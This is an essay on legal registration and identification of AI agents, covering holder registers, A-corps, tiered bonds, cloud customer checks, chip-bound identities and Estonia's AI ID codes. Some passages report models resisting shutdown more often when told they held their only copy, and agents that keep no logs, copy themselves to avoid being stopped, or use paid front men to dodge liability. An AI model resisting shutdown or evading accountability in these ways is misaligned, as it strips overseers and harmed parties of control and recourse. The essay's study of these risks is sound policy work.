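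Her control has limits, though. Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring and enforcement might not work well for agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. A purchasing agent could place forty orders while its owner is at lunch. A car's keeper has to answer a letter about how the car was driven, even if she was asleep while someone else drove it. The holder of an agent's registration could have the same duty to respond, and whether she must pay for a mistake she could not have prevented could be a separate legal question.

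The software company can do more about the agent itself, because it can correct the fault for all 2,000 shops. Its billing records also show which shop each agent was serving. It could work as the holder if it had to name the shop on request, as a car hire firm names its customer. The printing firm would have to wait for an answer and rely on the company's records. This may still be the better arrangement for a household that asks an assistant to reorder cat food, because it keeps private customers' names out of the register.

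The laboratory is easy to find but would be little help. It may not know that the shop exists, and it could stop the agent only by cutting off the software company and all its customers. If the software company ran its own downloaded copy of the model, the laboratory could not do even that.

For agents that businesses use, the best choice is probably to register the business as the keeper and list the software company in a second field. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) divide the information similarly. In their scheme, the agent has to register and link itself to a principal, and its profile lists the provider and the underlying models. The software company could file the entries for its customers, since it already knows which businesses rent its agents.

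The second field would matter if, for example, the software company had told the agent to favour printers that pay the company a commission on large orders. The agent would be serving the company as well as the shop. Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, lacks the tools to deal with how firms actually build and use AI agents. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, have more confidence in existing law, including the rules that make employers liable for what their staff do. A court could probably settle the dispute over the mugs under existing law, but only after the printing firm had found out whom to sue.

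### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues use the term *thin identity* for a link between an agent's act and a human principal. They compare it with the rules that make banks check their customers' identities. A register of holders would provide this link. They use *thick identity* for a way to tell agents apart as separate units with fairly stable goals of their own, so that the law can penalise the one that misbehaved.

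Arbel and colleagues make the case for thick identity by comparing agents with employees. If a Walmart employee murders someone, the law punishes the employee, who could have prevented the death by not committing the crime. Fining Walmart alone would do little good if its managers had no warning. An AI agent also makes many decisions that no human reviews, so if the shop's owner took reasonable care, penalizing her would not prevent the next bad order. Arbel and colleagues argue that a capable agent would avoid causing harm if losing money or computing power as a result made its goals harder to achieve. They do not assume that agents are conscious or feel fear.

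A penalty has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that people blame Anna whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will take the blame while Betty carries on, and only punishing both will deter them. Copies of an agent could be indifferent to each other, like the first pair, or share a goal, like the second. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues cite, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy.

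Thick identity is a much more speculative aim than thin identity. Cowen and Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes an "incidence problem", in which the mix of model, code and context that makes a decision may differ from the legal entity that pays for it. Vehicle law never needed thick identity because nobody tries to deter a vehicle. The printing firm doesn't need it either, because it wants its £9,000 and can use thin identity to find out whom to ask.

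### A company run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose to provide both kinds of identity through an *A-corp* (algorithmic corporation), a new type of company that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A change of ownership would take effect only when it appeared in a public record, as with land in some places. They add in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that an A-corp would have to disclose its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

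Suppose the shop's owner forms an A-corp, puts £5,000 into it and lets the purchasing agent run it. The agent receives a secret digital key, and a national registry publishes the matching public key. The agent can then start helpers and give each one a token with narrow limits, so one helper may look up prices and another may spend up to £100. The printing firm's software checks the token against the registry in a fraction of a second and refuses any order outside the token's limits.

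An order with a valid signature would bind the A-corp. The A-corp could not argue that a helper had exceeded its authority, because the law would not treat the helper as separate from the A-corp. This is simpler than the present law on employees, under which a court may have to decide whether someone was acting within their job. But the A-corp could lose everything it owns through one careless token.

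Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop from that risk. An agent that depends on the A-corp's money for computing power would have a strong reason to give broad authority only to agents that share its goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear, so no official would have to work out which agents had the same goals.

This is plausible for an agent that plans far ahead and needs the money. It is less convincing for a rented purchasing agent, because the shop's owner decides how much money stays in the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might take out all the assets and close the A-corp, but think a successful owner might instead let the agents spend some of the money on their own goals. The A-corp ties the mug order to the shop's owner whether or not the agent cares about money.

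### Registration in tiers

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, also borrows from company law but proposes three levels of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status, with protections meant to encourage voluntary registration. Full registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims up to a set amount, and a contract, readable by both people and software, on how to settle disputes.

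The bond addresses a weakness in the A-corp, which may not have enough money to cover a loss. A £10,000 bond would cover the printing firm's whole £9,000 loss, whereas an A-corp with £5,000 would leave the firm £4,000 short. A shop that only buys teaspoons could stay on the basic level and avoid the cost of the bond.

Werbach expects registration to give insurers the information they need, and the benefits of insurance to attract more registrations without a government mandate. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with the AI, a money launderer prefers an agent without a name, and an ordinary business may not want to spend time checking. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to register and businesses to check, perhaps starting with finance and health care. They are right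 about people who never agreed to deal with an agent, as Scott Shambaugh's experience with MJ Rathbun suggests. But the printing firm could have refused large orders from agents without a bond.

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which software would check an agent's acts against legal terms while the agent worked. AULA would also register AI systems and data as legal objects, each attached to "one or more identified legal persons". The register could therefore list both the shop and the software company. This would help if one disappeared, but each might blame the other, so the entry should still identify which to contact first.

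AULA also addresses the value an agent creates, which the other proposals discuss less. Over a year, the shop's agent might build a detailed record of which suppliers give discounts and which deliver late. The software company may want to use that record for its other customers, and the shop may want to take it to a new provider. A register that names who is responsible for the agent does not settle who owns what the agent has learned, just as DVLA's register does not show who owns a car.

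### Agents that nobody owns

Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, divides agents into three categories in an article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. In the first, one firm both builds and deploys the agent. In the second, the developer and deployer are separate but known, as with the shop's agent. In the third, nobody can identify either of them. Rajagopalan tests five areas of liability law on each category, including negligence and products liability. All five fail in the third category because there is nobody to hold responsible.

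Making such an agent a legal person would not help much. A claimant could name the agent in a lawsuit, but there would be nobody to represent it, no money to claim and no way to make it stop. Rajagopalan notes that the law has treated corporations, Hindu idols and rivers as legal persons, but always through humans whom a court could question or replace. The article recommends borrowing from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones and other vehicles. Agents would need registration, identification, identity checks, financial backing and records covering their whole life, and an authority could suspend them.

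Cowen and Pearson mention several ways an agent can lose its owner. Its creator may die, it may belong to a shell company with no money, or it may come at the end of a chain of agents too long for anyone to trace back to the person who started the first. Some people cut the link between agent and owner on purpose. Cowen and Pearson say platforms already let people create agents that keep no logs, have no off switch and copy themselves when someone tries to stop them.

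Rajagopalan compares an unregistered agent to a stateless ship. A ship that flies no country's flag can expect ports to turn it away, and businesses could likewise refuse an agent with no registration. The rule would apply to the businesses because the agent has no owner. Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, defends this approach as a standard way to enforce the law, and sometimes the only one available, provided that legislators adopt it openly. He contrasts it with past cases in which American officials privately pressured banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers.

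Refusal works only on agents that need something from law-abiding businesses. Cowen and Pearson admit that agents could use private computers or stolen credentials, and that the rule would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. AULA's designers warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Such agents could operate without the businesses best placed to refuse them. Registration can reduce the number of ownerless agents by making them less useful, but any that remain would still have no owner.

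### Front men and empty companies

A registered holder with little money may be useless to a claimant. Cowen and Pearson describe an agent that pays such a person to open a bank account on its behalf. Victims could sue that person but would recover almost nothing, and the person would have nobody to sue in turn. A human who wanted to run agents without answering for them could use the same trick, just as some British drivers already use nominee keepers.

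Broughel replies that banks already face this problem. People get around customer checks with fake identities and shell companies, yet nobody concludes that banks should stop checking. He would judge a system by whether it improves behaviour overall. That standard is fair, but Broughel accepts that AI could make the problem much bigger. An agent could approach thousands of potential nominees in an afternoon. A registry could look for a student who suddenly holds 400 purchasing agents, but it would struggle to notice if those agents were spread across 400 students.

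A different worry is limited liability, which means that a company's owners can lose what they put into the company but generally not their other property. Hadfield and her co-authors warn that people might escape liability by shifting it to an agent with legal personhood. In the mug example, the shop's owner would lose her £5,000 and the printing firm would lose the other £4,000.

Arbel and colleagues respond that courts can already hold owners personally liable if they underfund a company, mix its money with their own, or use it to hide fraud. Limited liability also doesn't protect an owner who orders the agent to do something wrong. They see limited liability partly as a reward for registering, and would reconsider it if too many victims went unpaid. This is a reasonable answer for a printing firm, which could look up the A-corp's finances and ask for payment in advance, but not for a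 cyclist injured by an A-corp's delivery van. British drivers must carry insurance for such injuries, and A-corps that could hurt strangers should have to as well.

A determined owner might form a thousand A-corps and abandon each one after a fraud. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage this. They add that splitting into so many companies would disrupt ordinary business, which is why AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Cowen and Pearson doubt that the argument about disruption applies to an agent with no ordinary business. Such an agent could also leave its claims history behind, so an insurer would treat it as a new customer with a clean record. Requiring a large deposit for each registration would make it expensive to keep forming and abandoning companies, but it would also keep out small shops.

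### Six things that can happen to an agent

The shop's owner only rents the agent, so she cannot sell it unless she sells the shop. The buyer would then take over the rental account and the agent's instructions, memory and supplier logins. This resembles the sale of a car, but other changes to an agent are harder to compare to anything that happens to a vehicle.

| Event | Example | Nearest vehicle event | Change to the register |
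|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | The owner sells the shop and its agent account | Sale of a car | New holder and date |
| Change of model | The software company switches to another laboratory's model | New engine | Same holder; new model and date |
| Copying | A friend's shop gets a copy of the agent | None | New entry for the friend's shop |
| Splitting | The agent starts seventeen helpers | None | No new entry; helpers use the agent's ID |
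| Merging | Two shops join and combine their agents' memories | Building one car from two | One entry that lists both earlier ones |
| Abandonment | The shop closes but the agent keeps running | Abandoned car | Old holder remains until the entry expires |

A change of model can alter an agent's behaviour overnight while its name stays the same. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about a ship whose planks are all replaced. They ask when an agent with new model weights, instructions and memories stops being the original one. A register can avoid the puzzle, since the shop is responsible for the agent before and after the change. DVLA treats engines in a similar way. The keeper reports a new engine, and the car keeps its registration number. The date of a model change still matters, because it could show that the mug order came the morning after the software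 company switched models. The shop would then have a good reason to ask the company to pay.

A copy of an agent may include only its instructions, or also months of its conversations with suppliers. Both shops' agents might send the printing firm the same introduction and have the same record of past orders. The firm can tell them apart only if each has its own key, so the friend's shop should not receive the original key with the copy.

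Scrapping a car produces a certificate that it no longer exists, but nobody can certify this for an agent, because someone could restart it from a forgotten backup. The shop can close the agent's entry in the register and cancel its keys, which at least prevents a restarted copy from ordering in the shop's name from any supplier that checks.

### When the old holder stops answering

Under British vehicle law, letters about a car go to the old keeper until someone reports the sale. Suppose the shop is sold on 1 May, its agent places a bad order with the printing firm on 5 May, and the seller reports the sale to the registry on 10 May. Under the same rule, the firm's letter about the order goes to the seller, who names the buyer. The rule works here because the seller knows who bought the shop and wants to stop receiving the letters.

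The seller should have a duty to respond rather than to pay. She could not control the agent on 5 May, and it would be harsh to charge her £9,000 for sending a form nine days late. But if she cannot or will not name the buyer, the printing firm should be able to claim from her. British parking law treats car hire firms similarly.

For a rented agent, the software company could prevent a gap between the sale and the report by refusing to move the account until the registry had confirmed the new holder. The A-corp proposal prevents the gap by giving an unrecorded sale no legal effect.

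A dishonest seller has the opposite incentive. After a fraud, she might quickly report a sale to someone who does not exist. DVLA's online form does not require any confirmation from the buyer, but an agent registry could release the old holder only after the new one accepts the transfer with their own key. It should also refuse to backdate changes, so that the name recorded at the time of the fraud stays on file.

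The rule is less useful for the other events. When someone copies an agent, the old holder still has the original and must keep answering for it. If the copy uses the original's key, the old holder will receive letters about both, which is a good reason to issue a new key. When two agents merge, both old holders should answer until one of them takes over the combined entry. If the holder has died or the company has closed, nobody will answer the letters. If entries expired unless renewed, as American drone registrations do, these names would eventually drop off the register. Suppliers that check the register would then refuse the agent, even if it was still running.

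### Buying a good reputation

ERC-8004 is a technical standard for agents that use Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain). According to *Registering the Machine*, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the cryptocurrency companies MetaMask and Coinbase produced it in August 2025. It sets up three registries, for agents' identities, reputations and independent checks on their work.

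The identity registry issues a token for each agent, and whoever holds the token controls the agent's entry. The holder can transfer the token. The agent's identifier and the ratings customers have left under it stay the same after a transfer.

Suppose a purchasing agent has paid 4,000 invoices on time. Its owner sells the registration token to a fraudster, who connects it to a different agent, orders £50,000 of goods on 30 days' credit and vanishes. Each supplier sees a genuine identifier and payment record, but the previous owner built that record using different software.

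The car trade separates a car's history from its driver's. A service record passes to the buyer because it describes the car, while a no-claims discount on insurance stays with the driver who earned it. An agent's rating for prompt payment mostly reflects its owner, so it should not pass to the buyer. Its rating for accurate orders reflects the software and might reasonably carry over, at least until the provider changes the model.

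The blockchain records each transfer, so a careful supplier could look for a recent one and ignore ratings from before it. Registries could make this easier by showing the date of the last transfer next to the score. But no transfer would be recorded if the owner sold the secret key that controls the token, or the company that holds it. A blockchain address also doesn't reveal anybody's name, so a supplier could learn that the owner had changed without learning who either owner was.

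A draft standard that the IETF published in April 2026 would tie each identity to a physical device, so that nobody could extract, copy or transfer the identity. Creating a thousand false identities would become much more expensive, because it would take a thousand devices. Agents without such a device could still take part but would start with a lower level of trust. This is the nearest proposal to a VIN. But the identity belongs to the device, and an owner could presumably still sell the device or run different software on it. The scheme would also suit a shop with its own computer better than one whose agent runs on rented machines.

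### 144 million entries a day

Suppose a million agents are running at any moment, and each is replaced after ten minutes. A register of every instance would need 144 million new entries a day, and would outgrow Britain's register of 53 million vehicles in under nine hours.

Changes of keeper are a closer comparison, since each one puts a new name in the register. In the 2023 roadside survey, a fifth of licensed vehicles had changed hands in about nine months. At that rate, all the vehicles on DVLA's database would have roughly 14 million changes of keeper a year. The true number may be quite different, because the survey's cameras miss parked cars, but the agents would reach 14 million in less than two and a half hours.

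Computers could probably handle the volume. Arbel and colleagues note that Let's Encrypt answers more than 4 billion requests a day about whether websites' security certificates are still valid. Checking who is behind each new entry would be harder. Even at a penny each, 144 million checks a day would cost £1.44 million, and most would confirm the same names again. The register would also become a minute-by-minute record of what every business was doing with its agents.

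Registering holders would take far fewer entries than registering agents. Moltbook's database had about 88 agents for each owner. At that ratio, used here only as an illustration, a million agents would have about 11,400 holders.

| What to register | Number of entries | What the printing firm learns | What it must still ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | About 11,400 | The shop's name and address | Logs showing which agent placed the order |
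| Holders and long-lived agents | 11,400, plus one for each long-lived agent | Also the agent's provider, model and past transfers | Logs showing which instance placed the order |
| Every instance | 144 million new ones a day | Which instance placed the order | Logs showing why it ordered 3,000 mugs |

The middle option is the best of the three. Every business that runs agents would register once. An agent would get its own entry under that business if it had its own account, money or ratings, which someone might sell or a supplier might rely on. Short-lived helpers would carry a signed reference to the holder but have no entry of their own. The register could then handle agents of any lifespan, as Hadfield and her co-authors require.

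The holder or its provider would have to keep logs of what the helpers did, since the helpers would be gone by the time anyone complained. A holder that could not produce the logs should be responsible for the order, whichever helper placed it.

A rule based on accounts, money and ratings is harder to avoid than one based on running time, because an agent that gave them up would have trouble buying goods on credit. Requiring an entry for any agent that runs for more than, say, an hour would be simpler, but providers could restart their agents every 59 minutes. Drone makers already design models to weigh just under 250 grams to stay below a similar threshold.

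## 2026: agents that run on rented or shared computers

The shopkeeper's server log has a network address for each of the forty disputed orders. Which firm holds the records needed to trace each address depends on where the agent was running.

### Where agents run and who keeps the records

A household shopping assistant usually runs on its provider's servers, alongside thousands of other customers' agents. A programmer may instead run an agent on a rented virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. A cloud company can run dozens of virtual machines on one physical server. A bank might keep its agents on its own servers, and a hobbyist can run an agent on a laptop.

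| Where the agent runs | Who has the customer's name and payment details | Whose address the website sees | Who has the agent's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's shared servers | Provider | Provider's, or its cloud company's | Provider |
| Rented cloud machine | Cloud company | Cloud company's | Customer, on the rented machine |
| Company's own servers | Company's internet provider | Company's | Company |
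| Personal computer | Home internet provider | Home connection's | User |

The model often runs on a different computer from the agent. Unless the agent uses a downloaded model, it sends a request to a model company's computers at each step, and that company can link the requests to the account that pays for them. For an agent on shared servers, that account normally belongs to the provider, so the model company may never learn the customer's name.

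Payment records last longest, because tax law requires businesses to keep them for years. Model companies often delete business customers' requests within about a month, and some customers arrange for nothing to be stored. The British government can order an internet provider to keep connection records for up to 12 months, while the United States has no such general rule. Logs on a rented machine are usually lost when the customer deletes the machine.

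The shopkeeper's own log may disappear first. On Ubuntu, a common server operating system, the Nginx web server keeps 14 days of logs by default. Cardholders can often dispute a purchase for up to 120 days, so a shop that never changed the default may no longer have the logs from the time of the purchase when complaints arrive.

### From a log line to a person

Suppose that the shopkeeper did keep the log, and that the agent ran on a rented cloud machine.

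1. The log shows an address and a time, 02:14:07 on 3 March. A public directory of internet addresses shows that the address belongs to a cloud company.
2. The shopkeeper complains to the cloud company. It may warn or suspend its customer, but it will not normally give a stranger the customer's name. The police or a court can require it to do so.
3. The cloud company looks up which customer had the address at that moment. It needs the exact time, because another customer may have had the address by 02:30.
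4. The account leads to some personal details. According to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), by the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, cloud companies collect no uniform set of details but normally require an email address and a payment method.
5. The police ask the bank that issued the payment card for the cardholder's name and address.
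6. The police ask the cardholder who was using the account and what that person told the agent to do.

The trace can fail at several of these steps. If the agent ran on its provider's shared servers, hundreds of agents may have been using the same address at 02:14:07. The provider could tell them apart by port, a second number attached to each connection, but web servers do not normally record it. Without the port number, the provider has to search its own logs for the forty orders.

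At the third step, the cloud company's customer may be a reseller that rents machines to other people. The bureau warned that foreign resellers "might not track identity", in which case the police would have no identity records to demand from them. It added that hackers can quickly move to replacement machines after an attack, so an investigator may find the right account only after its user has abandoned it.

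Tracing a stolen account or card leads to its victim, much as tracing a cloned number plate leads to an innocent keeper. If the cloud company is abroad, the police may need help from another country's authorities, and the records may be gone before it arrives. If someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, there is no host or model company to ask. The internet provider can name whoever pays for the connection, but in a shared house that may not be the person who ran the agent.

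OpenAI and Hugging Face avoided most of these steps in July 2026 by voluntarily comparing their records, but a shopkeeper with a few hundred pounds at stake is unlikely to get the same help.

### Hosts compared with car hire firms

A British hire firm does not have to pay a customer's parking charge if it supplies the customer's details and signed agreement. Under a similar rule for computing, a cloud company would stay off the register of agents but would have to identify its customers and name them on lawful request.

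A cloud company is in a similar position to a car hire firm. It has a contract with its customer and a record of when each rental began and ended. It also controls access more effectively, because it can switch off a machine in seconds, while a hire firm usually has to wait for its car to come back. If the police ask in time, the cloud company can preserve a copy of the machine's disk.

Some services rent out computing power for less than a second, to run one small program. Nobody could check a passport for each rental, but a host could check a customer once, when the account opens, and link every later rental to that account. Car clubs already work in a similar way. They check a member's driving licence when the member joins and then let the member hire cars by the hour.

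Sharing causes more trouble because sixty customers can use the same server at once, whereas a hire car has only one driver at a time. Naming all sixty would help the shopkeeper very little. To identify the right one, the host would have to record, to the second, which customer was using which address, and which port if several customers shared the address.

Hire contracts usually forbid customers to rent the car to someone else, but reselling computing power is an ordinary business. The software company behind the kitchenware shop's agent might rent its servers from a cloud company and rent out agents to 2,000 shops. This is closer to the case of the leased hatchback, where an engineering firm sits between the leasing company and the driver. Rules copied from British parking law, which passes a charge down only one step, would stop at the software company, while rules copied from section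 172 would reach the shop.

An agent can also use several hosts at once. It might run its main program on one company's machines, send its model requests to a second company, and rent a web browser from a third. The shopkeeper sees only the third company's address. Even if all three keep perfect records and name their customers correctly, it's possible that none of them knows who wanted the orders placed.

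Hosts are therefore well placed to identify their direct customers and say which are resellers, but not to say who instructed an agent. To find that out, a host might have to examine what its customers' machines were doing, which would be far more intrusive than keeping a list of names. A duty on hosts also wouldn't cover agents on computers that people own, just as the hire rules don't cover private cars.

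### The American proposal of January 2024

The United States has considered a rule of this kind. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose one. Three years later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft, which covered companies that rent out processing power, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their choice.

These companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and have a procedure for those they could not verify. They would also have had to keep the records for at least two years after a customer closed or last used an account, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). A company with a good enough programme to prevent abuse could have applied for an exemption.

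The draft also covered customers who rent the computers out to others. Trump's order applied to any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", and the draft required American hosts to make their foreign resellers check their own customers. A host would have had to drop a reseller that failed to comply within 30 days, according to the National Law Review. This would have given hosts a strong reason to find out which customers were resellers.

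But the proposal was about foreign hackers. If someone in Texas rented a machine in Virginia to run an agent that cheated a shop in Ohio, the host would not have had to verify that customer's identity. Another part of the draft would have required hosts to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, but not those who only ran an agent on an existing model.

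Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. The department appears neither to have issued a final rule nor to have formally withdrawn the proposal. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order behind the training reports, but the customer checks originated in Trump's own order.

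### Cost, privacy and whether checks work

The hosting industry strongly opposed the draft. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and domain name companies, contrasted the government's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per check with a survey of banks. The banks reported that each customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. Checking 10,000 new customers a year would cost a host $390,000 at the government's rate and at least $5 million at the banks' rates.

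The banks' figures are a poor guide to what a host would pay, because a bank may have to work out who owns a corporate client and where its money comes from, while a host could start by confirming a name and address. The government's estimate may still be too low for difficult cases, such as a small foreign company with no public records. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that other industries already have similar requirements, which shows that customer checks are possible but not that a small web host can afford them.

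The coalition's point about scope is harder to answer, because a host cannot know which customers are foreign until it has checked all of them. A rule about foreigners would in practice cover everyone. The coalition also feared that the draft's definition could include blogging platforms and VPNs (services that hide a user's network address). It argued that the government should not make everyone "get a license to use the Internet".

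A narrower definition would answer part of this objection. Someone who publishes a blog does not need the same checks as someone who rents a machine that can run any program. The government could also limit who sees the records. Trump's order required limits on outside access to them, and a host could keep customers' names private until it received a lawful request. Thousands of hosts would still hold identity documents that thieves want to steal, so recording that a check took place would be safer than storing a copy of every passport.

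Some also doubt that the checks would catch the people they target. In September 2023 a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications concluded that the checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by malicious foreign actors, in a passage the coalition quotes. Some respondents to a 2021 government consultation had also argued that skilled hackers would get around them. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, complained in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had published little evidence that the rule was needed or would work.

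These doubts are reasonable for professional hackers, who can use stolen identities. They apply less to a careless owner whose agent sends abuse or places bad orders, since that owner may not have planned to hide. An accurate customer record would help find that person, but only if the rule also covered domestic customers.

ITIF also warned that the rule could make foreign customers distrust American cloud companies, because the United States government might appear to be interfering with those companies. Customers who left could move to hosts with weaker checks and become harder to trace, which is a good argument for countries to adopt similar rules together.

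### Remote access to American chips

The United States has since gone further in identifying customers for a different purpose, keeping advanced computing power from China and some other countries. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made some chip export licences conditional on the buyer checking its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Applicants also had to list remote users who were based in, or had parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

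Until November, however, a data centre outside China could generally rent a Chinese company remote access to its American chips. The bureau had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that exception. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance, counted across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim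 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January. According to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from avoiding export restrictions by renting computers in third countries.

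The rule gives large data centres a reason to find out who owns their biggest customers, including those hidden behind a subsidiary. It shows that governments are willing to regulate rented computing power based on who uses it. But it would not help the shopkeeper, because an agent that places forty orders needs a tiny fraction of one chip, and the rule concerns where a customer's parent company is based.

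### Europe and China

The European Union has no general rule requiring hosts to verify their customers. Campaigners asked for one during negotiations over the Digital Services Act, but the final law placed the main duty to check identities on online marketplaces, which must collect traders' names, addresses and identity documents. A separate cybersecurity directive requires verification of the contact details behind domain names. These rules do not help to find an agent's owner who has neither a marketplace shop nor a domain name.

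Europe has done more to speed up requests for existing records. From 18 August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence lets authorities investigating a crime in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over data, normally within ten days. The regulation does not require the provider to check that the name on an account is genuine, and a shopkeeper with a civil claim cannot use it.

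China's stricter cybersecurity law requires people to give their real identities when they sign up for internet access, domain names and many online services. This makes tracing easier for a government that also punishes political speech. Countries that want to trace harmful agents without creating the same danger would need to limit which requests to identify a customer a host may answer.

### Tying an agent's identity to a chip

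Customer checks identify whoever rents a machine. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes identifying the agent instead, through a security chip in its computer. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, and no IETF working group has adopted this one. The April 2026 version was intended to become a standard, but the October version is labelled experimental and will expire on 30 April 2027 unless Drake renews it. Drake works for 1id.com, which the draft lists as already using the system, so Drake has an interest in its success.

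Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that holds secret keys and never reveals them. The manufacturer certifies a key unique to each chip. To register an agent, a company called a registrar checks the certificate and sends the chip a challenge that no other chip could answer. The chip creates a second key, which the agent uses to sign messages. The registry then records a fingerprint of the chip and refuses to give any other agent an identity based on that chip, even after the first agent has shut down.

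A thief who copies the agent's files therefore does not get its key. A USB security key costs perhaps £40, so buying one for each of a thousand false identities would cost about £40,000. That cost would discourage spammers, but not a fraudster who expects to steal £50,000 with a single identity.

The draft has five levels of assurance. The last column of the table shows which would suit an agent on a rented cloud machine.

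| Level | Where the key is | Physical limit on identities | On a rented cloud machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | Security chip in the computer | One per chip | Only for a customer with access to the physical chip |
| Portable | Smart card or USB key | One per device | Awkward, because the agent must be able to reach the device |
| Enclave | Protected part of a processor | None | If the host offers it |
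| Virtual | Imitation chip or similar service run by the host | None | Yes |
| Declared | Ordinary software | None | Yes |

A server that runs 200 agents for sixty customers normally has one security chip, so only one of those agents could have a sovereign identity. Each of the others would need a lower level or its own USB key, which a customer can't easily plug into a server in someone else's data centre. In the May version, Drake acknowledged that legitimate agents also run without security hardware, for example as small programs that a cloud company starts on request.

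When a customer stops renting a whole physical server, the chip stays behind. The registry never releases the chip's fingerprint, so the next customer cannot use it to register a new agent. According to the draft, the chip can also re-create the same signing key on demand. The next customer could apparently use that key to sign as the previous customer's agent, unless the previous customer had disabled it first. A car hire firm would have a similar problem if each customer's personal number plate stayed on the car.

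Drake handles shared machines with the virtual level, in which the host's software creates an imitation security chip for each virtual machine. This chip can protect one customer's key from other customers. But the host can create as many of these chips as it likes, and Drake does not claim in the draft that they limit how many identities a host could produce. A shop might reasonably accept a virtual identity from a well-known cloud company for a small order, but one from an unknown host would be worth much less.

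Agents can move up to a stronger group of levels but never down. A shop that registered its agent with the chip in an office computer could not later move that identity to a virtual chip in the cloud. It would have to keep using a physical device or start again with a new identity and no history. The rule prevents someone from taking over a strong identity through a weaker key, but it would inconvenience a business that wanted to stop running its own computers.

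The record in Drake's registry would not identify the agent's operator. The May version had an optional field for the operator's email address. The October version bars operators' contact details from the record but allows a registrar to keep them separately. If the same chip had signed all forty orders, the shopkeeper could prove that they came from one agent, but would still have to ask the registrar or the cloud company for the operator's name.

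## June to December 2026: the first bills and laws

In Drake's scheme, a private registrar or a cloud company would hold the name of an agent's operator. Estonia's government wants to put that name in a state register. Its cabinet approved a bill for this on 12 November 2026, five months after announcing the plan. Registration under the bill would be voluntary. No country yet appears to require every deployed AI agent to have an identified keeper.

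### The June announcement

On 17 June an advisory board set up by Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, agreed that the country should create "AI ID codes". According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), an agent with a code would act for a person, company or organisation within set limits, and others could check what it had done. One agent might be allowed only to view data, another to prepare a payment, and a third to spend up to a fixed amount. The government wanted people to be able to use an AI assistant without giving it access to everything they can reach themselves.

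Many readers abroad got a more dramatic impression. Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’* reported that each agent would receive its own code, and a Bloomberg headline said that Estonia would grant bots legal rights. A former Estonian minister wrote in a national newspaper that the country was preparing to create the world's first official non-human member of society.

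In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) argued that nearly all of this coverage had missed the point. In his account, the agent's user would get a second number, and the agent would get no rights. Luukas Ilves is a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, but he describes the essay as his personal reflections on a public discussion, and it does not set out government policy.

### A second personal code

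Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which state registers, banks, pharmacies and schools use to label their records. The code is not secret and appears on invoices and class lists. To sign in to a service or sign a document, a person also needs an ID card or phone and the right PINs. Ilves calls the code "an address, not a lock". Similarly, anyone can read a car's number plate, but nobody can use it to start the car.

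Estonians also use these codes to act for one another. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, with rights the company has granted her, so she never needs the owner's login. Parents can see their children's prescriptions. A company can let one employee prepare payments and allow only a board member to approve large ones. Ilves counted more than 191 permissions he could grant for tax and customs reporting alone. Each grant connects two codes and records what the recipient may do and until when.

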